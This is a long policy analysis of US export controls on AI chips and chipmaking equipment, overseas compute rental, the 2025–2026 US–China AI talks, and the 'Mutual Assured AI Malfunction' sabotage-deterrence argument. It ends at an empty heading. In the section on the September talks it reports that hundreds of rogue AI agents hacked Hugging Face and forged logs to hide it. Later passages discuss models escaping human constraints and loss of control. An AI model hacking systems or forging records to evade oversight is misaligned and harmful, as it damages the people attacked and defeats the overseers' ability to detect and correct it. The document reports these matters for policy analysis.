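The United States began asking the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China during the first Trump administration, and the Dutch government has never licensed one for export there. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of less advanced American machines. ASML and Tokyo Electron could make those sales instead, so on their own the American controls would have hurt American companies without slowing China much.

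In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding but published no text. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment that July, and in September the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. Neither government named China in its rules. In October 2023 the United States restricted more kinds of equipment, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch lists, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). An intermediary is more likely to give up sales if the state asking it to do so gives up the same sales.

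The threat became more explicit in 2024, when American officials reportedly told the Netherlands and Japan that they might apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron. That December Washington extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made machines, but it exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore were not exempt. The Dutch and Japanese governments kept the right to decide what their companies could sell by restricting those companies themselves.

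Japan and the Netherlands both depend on American military protection, but no government publicly tied that protection to limits on chipmaking machine exports. It probably mattered less as a bargaining point than as a reason for the two allies to share some of Washington's fears about China. Chip supply also seems to have played little part. In January 2025 the Biden administration's *AI diffusion rule* named 18 places that could buy advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists Japan and the Netherlands among them, but also Ireland and New Zealand, which have no comparable chipmaking machine industry to restrict.

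The EUV ban has held, partly because it is easy to check. ASML is the only seller, each machine is about the size of a bus, and customers depend on ASML's engineers to keep the machines working. The limits on older machines have worked less well. In the first half of 2024, China accounted for nearly half of ASML's system sales, mostly machines that the rules still allowed. Japan and the Netherlands could refuse to limit the servicing of machines already in China. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that in the worst case they might roll back their controls, which would let Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly.

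Helping the United States also exposed both governments to Chinese pressure. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, European carmakers ran short of parts, and within weeks the Dutch government suspended the order giving it control. Nexperia's chips have little to do with frontier AI, but the dispute showed how quickly China could hurt a government that acted against one of its companies.

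### Renting computing power abroad

For most of the time since 2022, Chinese companies could apparently rent the best chips even though they could not lawfully buy them. As demand fell in China, it rose in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres there sold the chips' output to customers in China. This was hardly smuggling, because the chips never entered China.

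The diffusion rule might have limited the trade, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Chips could then reach Chinese-owned companies outside China until officials moved to stop the shipments a year later, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). Even then, guidance of 31 May from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had.

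An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's total is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, which is very small compared with the 500,000 chips a year that Trump promised the UAE.

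The limit still applies if companies split the work between connected data centres, and it covers chips already abroad if their use changes. Existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule does not cover computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

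A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS will decide case by case, taking into account how well each country controls its exports and cooperates with American enforcement, so governments that police the trade get easier access. Chips for companies with American headquarters need no licence if the exporter reports the sales every month. The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could restrict imports from them or put offenders on its trade blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Threatening a country's exports in order to limit its data centres is full issue linkage, although military ties play no visible part.

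The exemption for American companies makes sense for security, but it weakens the bargain with governments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a host country earns 3 from Chinese customers and expects 5 from new data centres that need American chips. If American companies will build 3 of that 5 whatever the government does, only 2 depends on its cooperation, which is less than the 3 it would lose by turning the Chinese customers away. If refusing also risks import restrictions that would cost it 2, it has 4 at stake and should cooperate. The choice is simpler for an individual operator, which may get no more chips without a licence.

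Governments in the region were quick to cooperate, at least in public. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Malaysia had told its data centres to comply. Shortly before the rule, its trade minister had said they would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026) quotes Singapore as saying it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' laws. Singapore also began asking Washington for "trusted access" for its own companies, so it expects something in return for its cooperation.

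Washington's conduct gave these governments reasons for doubt. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes such rules. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sees this as a sign that the American government was split over whether to issue it. BIS had also advised earlier that selling computing power as a service was not subject to its controls, yet the new rule treats some of these sales as having been illegal since 2023. Data centres that followed the earlier advice now have less reason to trust new guidance. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, calls the rule's claims about past deals "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

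The rule also came out as Trump was leaving to meet Xi Jinping in China. An analyst quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* thought it could give him a "fresh bargaining chip". If host governments suspect that Washington will trade the rule away to Beijing, as it has already traded chip licences for rare earths, they have little reason to give up Chinese customers for good. But the timing also had a domestic reason, because a scandal had broken over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across South-east Asia. Singaporean and American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful.

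### What the restrictions have achieved

Smuggling has weakened the chip controls, though nobody knows by how much. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a CNAS study, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

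Export controls in one region tend to move chip smuggling to another. The United States restricted chip sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because chips were being diverted to China, and smuggling then grew in South-east Asia. The Carnegie Endowment expected new controls there to move it again, perhaps to India or Latin America. American officials seem to share this worry, since the November rule includes Brazil.

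Chipmaking equipment has also reached China in breach of export controls. In February 2026, Applied Materials paid a $252 million penalty for shipping equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company through its South Korean subsidiary without a licence. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the equipment's value of about $126 million. For a company that expects a fine of this size, breaking the rule pays only if the profit is large and the chance of being caught is low.

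Intermediaries also need help from the state asking them to enforce export controls. The United States can hardly blame a government for weak enforcement if it withholds the evidence that government needs. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that American investigators had done little to help its inquiry into servers sold by the American company Super Micro, despite repeated requests.

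Chinese companies' use of rented chips is better documented than the smuggling, though its scale is not. By most accounts of the law before November, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could legally rent American chips in South-east Asia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. A company might exaggerate the harm to lobby against a rule, or play it down to reassure investors. If the estimate is right, host countries have more influence over Chinese AI than their own small AI industries would suggest.

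Chinese chip production has grown, but from a low base. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC used older machines to make an advanced processor for a Huawei phone, which American officials had hoped to prevent. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The UAE's promised quota was two and a half times as large, and its chips were more powerful. Huawei's output has probably grown since, and China's state chip fund is putting close to $100 billion into the industry, according to CNAS. It is unclear how much of this the controls caused, because Beijing already wanted its own chip industry before 2022, but they gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy Chinese chips.

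The restrictions have not opened a wide gap between American and Chinese AI models. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released R1 in January 2025, little more than four months after OpenAI's comparable o1. A rival can partly make up for missing chips with better methods. But R1 does not show that computing power is unimportant, because DeepSeek had access to chips bought before the controls tightened and may have learned from OpenAI's outputs.

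The intermediaries have meanwhile gained capacity of their own. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. The five countries named in the November rule hold roughly 7 to 9 per cent of the world's operating data-centre capacity, according to an estimate by the bank DBS cited in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’: US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth*. The UAE has gone furthest. Washington distrusted it as a customer in 2023, and it is now building one of the largest AI campuses announced anywhere. Winter-Levy reports that supporters of strict controls fear such deals will add players to the race for advanced AI and make caution harder for all of them. A host government might also steal models from data centres on its soil, or seize the buildings as Egypt seized the Suez Canal. Nuclear patrons that restrained their allies did not usually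 offer them nuclear material in return, whereas these deals offer AI capacity itself.

### Whether chips buy alignment or push countries away

CNAS argues that the United States should offer other countries more computing power as well as withholding it. It expects countries that build on American chips and cloud services to adopt American security rules and keep Chinese suppliers out. Washington would keep the largest training centres at home or with its closest allies, and supply other partners with smaller amounts. Partners would keep needing American chips because the chips wear out or become outdated within a few years. G42 is the best evidence for this argument, because it gave up Huawei in exchange for a supply it could not get elsewhere.

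The Carnegie Endowment accepts that chips give Washington leverage but doubts that Washington can use it for everything at once. It suggests asking the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chips, and asking India to crack down on smuggling. It argues that negotiating separately with dozens of countries would overwhelm the officials who grant licences, and that some deals would waste the leverage, such as trading advanced chips for larger purchases of American soybeans. On this argument, the July 2026 decision on the UAE sets an awkward precedent, because other governments can now expect chips in return for military help or investment, with China as a secondary concern.

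Opponents of broad controls make a different objection, which Winter-Levy sets out at length. Countries refused American chips still want AI, so each restriction may give them a reason to depend less on the United States, which would weaken its leverage. After Washington restricted Saudi Arabia's purchases, the kingdom expanded its joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in Zhipu, a Chinese AI company. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow in the same way. Restrictions can also alienate allies, and CNAS itself notes that even close allies have begun to call for computing power that does not depend on the United States.

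How fast this happens depends mostly on whether China can export good chips in quantity. In 2024 it could not, and the Saudi investments bought Chinese models and partnerships rather than a substitute for Nvidia's chips. Washington is also trying to delay a Chinese substitute. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning may deter companies that also need American suppliers, but it will do little to deter those Washington has already cut off.

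Progress in AI methods also makes this exchange less effective. CNAS cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, two years from now the 750 H100s that a Chinese company can rent without triggering the November rule could train a model that takes 6,000 today. They would still fall far short of the frontier, which is also advancing. But if Washington wants to keep Chinese companies from reaching a fixed dangerous ability, it would have to halve the allowance every eight months to maintain the same protection. With each cut, the host countries would have to give up more Chinese business for the same reward.

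## The US–China talks on AI, 2025–2026

Chip controls act on Chinese developers through other countries and do not need Beijing's consent. Washington has also been negotiating with Beijing directly, and each side would like some restraint from the other. President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Over the same months, their governments bargained hard over minerals, tariffs and chips. The same officials oversaw the AI talks, which took place at the same time but were mostly separate from this bargaining.

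### Minerals for export rules

During the trade war of 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in products from mobile phones to weapons. Washington already limited sales of advanced chips, and adopted a rule extending its export blacklist to affiliates of the Chinese companies already on it. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and to stop retaliating against American chip makers. Washington postponed the affiliates rule and kept its higher tariffs suspended, both until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

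The clearest exchange of the period was affirmative linkage, but it loosened a US restraint on Chinese technology. China used it to get the suspension of a rule that would have made it harder for blacklisted Chinese companies to buy American technology through their affiliates. Neither government promised to limit any AI work.

China has been slow to keep its promises on minerals. At the May summit, nearly seven months after promising to eliminate the controls, it again promised to address American shortages, this time of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium among others, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) reports that in November the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, was still urging Vice Premier He Lifeng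 to take "concrete actions" on China's past commitments. China may be releasing minerals gradually to keep some leverage for the next round of talks.

Even so, the two governments extended the truce in September, though only until 10 January 2027, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU abordan por videoconferencia rebajas arancelarias mutuas* (2026). Each side can see roughly what the other is doing, because governments publish their tariffs and manufacturers notice when magnets stop arriving. A promise to hold back a training run would be much harder to check.

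China's minerals also limit how far Washington can press its chip controls. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, so it could restore the ban by not renewing the suspension. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thought Beijing should hold off on new rare-earth controls because they would wreck the truce. On this issue, China is the state making the demand, and it wants to restrain American export policy.

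Chip licences were the obvious thing for Washington to offer in exchange for limits on Chinese AI. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a tier below its best, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. Washington did not ask Beijing to limit anything in return.

In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States on China, described a "paucity of orders" for it as China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Bessent had a reason to play down the sales, because critics say the licences help a rival. But if he is right, offering more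 H200 licences would win very little restraint. Chinese laboratories would want newer chips much more, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November he wanted to sell China only "older chips". Renting newer chips abroad was also worth more to those laboratories than buying H200s, but Washington restricted such rentals without publicly offering to lift the restrictions in exchange for anything.

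### What the three summits said about AI

Around the time of the May summit, Bessent proposed a protocol to keep the most powerful AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal hackers. The White House's account of the summit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the reopening of China's market to American beef, but does not mention AI.

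By September AI had become a more urgent issue. In July nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide it. Chen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. According to Chen, it had floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. It was also worried about a future Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and wanted to raise Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models.

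Bessent and He Lifeng led the first session that month, a few days before Xi reached Washington, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the announcement. Trump prefers to call AI of any kind "super intelligence," so the title does not mean that the talks cover only machines far more capable than people.

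The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words but calls the technology AI. It lists them seventh of eight items, after drug enforcement and before two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. Neither text makes the dialogue or the channel conditional on any other item. Neither defines an incident, and Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

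In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) follows. Trump told reporters on his return that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", without giving details. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. Since then, a run of technology outages in the US had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

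Bessent reported the most specific result in a television interview on 20 November, saying that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In one description of the agreement, he said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, he said neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses its target, while the second would let the drone choose alone if a person had ordered the operation.

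VOA reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. On the same day in Shenzhen, however, the leaders and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Russia's part in that declaration may explain why it left out AI, but the US and Chinese governments could have included the understanding in their own accounts of the bilateral meeting. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise public in November 2024, when the White House announced that both had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

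TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to say which operations count as major and how much a human has to do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves each recommendation in a few seconds is still "involved", and an outsider could not tell that officer from one who had thought about it. Both countries also give up little by making the promise, since neither military is known to want an AI that starts major operations without orders, and the promise does not limit what either country builds.

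The dialogue has met at least once, and its second session was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese account with links to state media, Beijing wanted the two sides to agree first on what counts as a serious risk or a severe loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. These aims are sensible, but they show how little the September agreement had settled. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) suggests that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system, which is closer to restraint than a hotline is.

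### Whether the talks linked anything to restraint

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Treasury's actions fit this account. It helped write the November chip rule while Bessent was preparing the AI talks, so he was well placed to offer a softer rule in exchange for some Chinese limit on AI. Washington went ahead with the rule instead, and Bessent said afterwards that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China objected to the rule as a trade matter and went ahead with the AI talks.

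A private exchange is possible and would leave little trace. But a government that had used chip policy to obtain something would normally have loosened its chip limits, and the limits became tighter instead.

The AI talks themselves do look like a modest inducement. Chen reports that Chinese officials saw them as a major result of the September summit and repeatedly stressed their importance to their American counterparts. Washington could therefore please Beijing simply by holding the talks, because they treat China as the other leading AI power. That may have helped the atmosphere for trade, but it did not require China to hold any model back.

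The risk of retaliatory linkage is greater. The first AI session was part of the trade consultations, and Bessent and He Lifeng run both, so a collapse of the trade truce could easily end the AI dialogue too. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It could also suspend the incident channel, and the kind of crisis that might lead it to do so is when the channel would be most useful.

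Some specialists want the subjects kept apart for this reason. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the exchange should not be a negotiation in which one side makes concessions in return for action by the other. It recommends that technical experts meet regularly and that any talks on export controls proceed separately. Limits on releases could come later, once there is some trust. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments and no one-sided advantage. Clearly hostile acts by either state would be handled elsewhere.

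This is good advice for sharing facts about accidents. If an AI agent from one country breaks into the other's infrastructure, both governments gain from learning quickly that nobody ordered it, and neither needs a concession in return for making contact. The advice is less helpful for restraint that requires a government to give something up. Brookings hopes that trust will eventually make release limits possible, but a government may trust its rival completely and still not want to give up a profitable line of business.

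### Keeping powerful models from everyone else

Bessent's idea of keeping powerful models from non-state actors is the most promising subject for joint restraint, because neither country would have to stop competing with the other. Trump's phrase "the two of us" suggests an arrangement like the superpowers' collusion over nuclear weapons.

The protocol would have to cover more than theft and smuggling. Several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, have published *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot withdraw such a model or see who is using it, and users can retrain it to stop it refusing harmful requests. American companies have released open models too, but they keep their strongest ones on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and close accounts. An agreement that secured American models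 but allowed the open release of equally capable Chinese ones would achieve almost nothing.

Distillation is a second way for dangerous abilities to spread. In June Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help make its K3 model. Distillation can copy much of a model's ability, but not the original company's account checks and monitoring. If the laboratory that did the copying then publishes its model's weights, anyone with enough computers can use an ability that an American company had kept behind a login. A protocol would therefore have to cover both open release and distillation, at least for models above some level of danger.

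China would give up much more than the United States under these two rules. It would have to stop publishing its strongest models, which attract developers and customers around the world who might otherwise use American services. It would also have to stop its laboratories from using distillation, an inexpensive way to learn from better models. A ban on distillation would mostly bind Chinese companies because American models have generally been stronger. Beijing therefore has reason to see the rules as Washington's commercial demands presented as safety measures.

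Chinese commentators have already indicated what China would want in return. Chen reports that a blog affiliated with state media argued shortly before the September talks that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. Equal treatment would probably mean compulsory testing of American models before release, or a limit on who can use the most dangerous ones. The United States has little of this to offer yet. Trump's June executive order set up only voluntary reviews that cover only cybersecurity, and the government had not published the criteria by early September. At a G20 meeting in the same week, the United States and China both backed the Carolina Principles, which discourage rules written specifically for AI.

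Invented figures can illustrate where a payment might help. Suppose that each government gains 6 if a dangerous ability stays away from non-state groups, and nothing if either country releases it. Suppose also that the United States loses 1 by keeping its models closed and China loses 5. If both keep their models closed, the United States gains 5 overall and China gains 1. Neither would then gain by breaking the arrangement, because a release from either country destroys the benefit for both. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain here than in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

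The difficulty is that China would lose its 5 for certain and gain its 6 only if the United States also kept to the deal. China therefore needs to be at least 83 per cent sure that no American company will release or lose such a model, while the United States needs to be only 17 per cent sure of China. If Washington added a concession worth 2 to China, such as a tariff cut, for as long as China kept its models closed, China's threshold would fall to 50 per cent. Washington would still gain 3 overall if the concession reduced its own payoff by 2. Advanced chips would be a poor concession, since they would help Chinese laboratories build stronger models.

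The deal could fail if Beijing thinks that criminals would mostly use these models against Americans. Its benefit may then be 4 instead of 6, and restraint would never be worth the 5 it gives up unless it got a concession. A third country's open model could also undermine the deal, because it would have the same effect as an American leak and Chinese and American restraint could not prevent it. The two sides also differ on who should take part. Washington wants an arrangement between two powers, while Beijing, by Yuyuan Tantian's account, says it wants more countries to have a voice.

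A ban on publishing strong models would be fairly easy to monitor once the two sides had agreed on a test of danger, since open releases are public. Distillation is harder to prove, because Beijing could dispute an American company's evidence and the company would have to reveal some of its detection methods to make its case.

### Shared fear and the race

People who expect more from the talks point to a fear both governments share. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that both want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, and Samm Sacks of the think tank New America thought frontier agents could do massive damage to either country. Chinese companies have unveiled what they call Mythos-like products, so Beijing has to worry about agents from its own laboratories as well as American ones. In late August, China's cyberspace regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control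 risks".

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in November, publishing an essay that warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that runaway growth in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. This is better evidence of official concern than anything Xi says to Trump, because the journal is written for party members and its editors have less need to please Americans. But a government that fears losing control of AI can also respond by tightening control over its own laboratories, which doesn't require an agreement with Washington.

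The recent record supports the sceptics. Kyle Chan of Brookings called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan also thought Trump felt free to approve the talks because he believes the United States is ahead. If so, he could become less willing to talk as the Chinese catch up, just when American officials would most want limits on Chinese models. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, speaking after the Shenzhen meeting, saw no sign that summits would change Washington's choice to compete with China. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

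Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, and Trump said in November that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that believes this would not give up its lead for any concession on trade or Taiwan, and has no reason to expect its rival to do so. That rules out a linked bargain to limit frontier development itself. The two countries might still agree to keep dangerous models from third parties, since both could keep racing. But China competes partly by releasing open models, so stopping the spread of dangerous models is harder to separate from the race than it was for the nuclear superpowers, which did not compete by giving weapons away.

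Commercial interests also weigh against restraint. Trump has said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish, so the next American offer depends partly on which of them Trump listens to. Congress may narrow his options. The new Congress takes office in January, about a week before the truce is due to expire, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects its Democrats to push for stricter controls on high-end chips.

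## The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that would not trade away its lead in AI for any concession might still hold back if it expected rivals to sabotage its project before it was finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argues that the leading powers are already in it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a supplier of training data.

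### Why a state would fear a rival's lead

The argument begins with what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might gain weapons that let it subdue other countries without attacking their nuclear forces, such as a cyberweapon that cripples a whole country's infrastructure. It might also gain a "strategic monopoly" by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a missile defence that stopped any retaliation.

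Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to such a lead is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out all AI research themselves. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. A state that began six months before its rival would then make five years' worth of progress before the rival started.

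The leading state might also lose control of what it had built, which would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in a race would accept a risk of more than ten per cent. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A rival thus has reason to fear both the leader's success and its loss of control, and to stop the project before either happens.

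The threatened actions escalate from spying, through covert interference and open cyberattacks, to physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities, which may include threats to things unrelated to AI. The MAIM paper calls this the "default" because the means largely exist. Data centres are big and visible, nobody can defend those above ground from hypersonic missiles, and most AI companies have weak security. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened. On this view, states need a shared understanding that a bid for dominance will fail, but they do not need a treaty.

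### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return. Retaliation under MAD comes after the disaster and cannot undo it, whereas sabotage under MAIM is meant to stop a rival before it gets the dangerous capability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because a state that expects to lose its project does not need to know which rival will stop it.

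The threat of sabotage avoids one weakness of ordinary threats, which punish too late to change the decision. A state that sabotages a dangerous project in time gets what it wanted. But sabotage harms its target far less than nuclear retaliation would, and the target can rebuild and try again.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally compares the nuclear and AI cases and shows that the nuclear one is much more stable. A state considering a nuclear first strike has a chance π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. It loses I by striking, and suffers further damage D if the strike fails. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1−π)D)/π. With invented figures of 1 for I and 100 for D, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success needs a prize worth about 12, while one with a 10 per cent chance needs a prize worth 910. Secure nuclear forces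 keep the chance of success low, which makes it safe for each side to wait.

In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser has no second strike. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser is ruined too. Waiting is no longer safe, so states might attack early. This result depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything.

### When the threat would deter

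A simple example shows how likely sabotage must be to deter a state. Suppose a state gains G by completing its AI project, loses L if a rival stops it, and gets zero if it holds back. If p is the chance that a rival finds and stops the project, the state goes ahead when (1−p)G exceeds pL, or equivalently when p is below G/(G+L). If G is 10 and L is 15, the state goes ahead only if p is below 0.4.

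| Invented case | Chance of being found and stopped (p) | Expected result of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection 0.6, success of sabotage 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.5, so the state holds back |
| Detection 0.5, success 0.7 | 0.35 | +1.25, so it goes ahead |
| Detection 0.6, success 0.7, but only a 0.8 chance that the rival dares to act | 0.336 | +1.6, so it goes ahead |
| Detection 0.6, success 0.7, but L only 2 | 0.42 | +4.96, so it goes ahead |

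Small changes in what rivals can see or do are enough to stop the threat from deterring. If sabotage works less than 40 per cent of the time, the threat will not deter even if detection is perfect.

The last row reflects an objection from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the American research institute RAND. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state would lose essentially as much by halting a project as by having a rival wreck it, because either way it loses the programme. L counts only the losses, such as money already spent and ruined chips, that go beyond what the state would have given up by stopping. If L is small, a determined state has little reason not to attempt the project.

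Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against such a state. The state would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would show other governments what it intended. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to delay a rival, but in making it they partly give up the claim that MAIM deters. To deter a determined state, rivals would have to raise L by threatening something else it values.

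The illustration also assumes that holding back is safe. Suppose instead the state expects that if it stops, or is stopped, a rival will win the race and leave it with a loss of 5. With p at 0.42, going ahead now brings an expected loss of 2.6 (the earlier 0.5 plus 42 per cent of 5), which is smaller than the certain loss of 5 from holding back. A state will therefore accept the limit only if it is fairly sure that its rival's project would be stopped too, so sabotage has to be a real possibility on both sides.

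### What rivals can see

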